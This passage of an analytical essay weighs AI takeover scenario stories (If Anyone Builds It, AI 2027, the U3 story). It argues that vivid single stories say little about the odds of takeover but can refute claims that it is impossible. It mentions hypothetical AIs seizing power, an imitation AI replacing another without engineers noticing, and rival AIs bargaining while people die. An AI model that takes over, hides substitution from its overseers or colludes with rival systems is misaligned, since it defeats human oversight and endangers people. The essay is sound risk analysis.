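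A single story can't settle the earlier stages, however good it is. Suppose a detailed story has a 1% chance of coming true. The ending is certain if the other 99% consists of different routes to it, but has only a 1% chance if people keep control on all those routes. The story is the same in both cases, so readers can't judge how likely the ending is from the story's low probability or its vividness.

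Yudkowsky and Soares accept most of this. In If Anyone Builds It, they define an easy call as one where almost all paths have the same endpoint, and they say their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. They also warn that every detail is another chance to be wrong. Yet a well-chosen detail often makes a story easier for readers to believe. Yudkowsky and Soares call their own story more plausible than the real future will seem, "and thus less realistic".

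One possible story of a takeover among competing developers is still enough to refute the claim that competition makes a takeover impossible. The U3 story would do, provided that every step is possible, including the unexplained one where engineers fail to notice that an imitation has replaced Claudius. The race ending of *AI 2027* is a better counterexample, because the rival in it is strong enough to bargain and people die anyway. Likewise, the 2026 scenario refutes the claim that a rival could never help, if its steps are possible too.

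None of this shows how often a single winner would emerge, and the popularity of such stories isn't evidence either. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they chose their setup because it was "plausible and easy to write", and a lone AI is easier to write about than five. It needs only one set of goals and one plan, though Clymer found even that almost too hard. With five near-equal systems, the writer must also work out what each knows about the others, what it could offer them and whether they would believe it. Kokotajlo and colleagues had only two such systems in *AI 2027* and still left out the terms of the deal in the race ending. Writers would probably prefer a single winner whether or not one was likely, so we can infer very little about the odds from two long stories of 2025 that have one.
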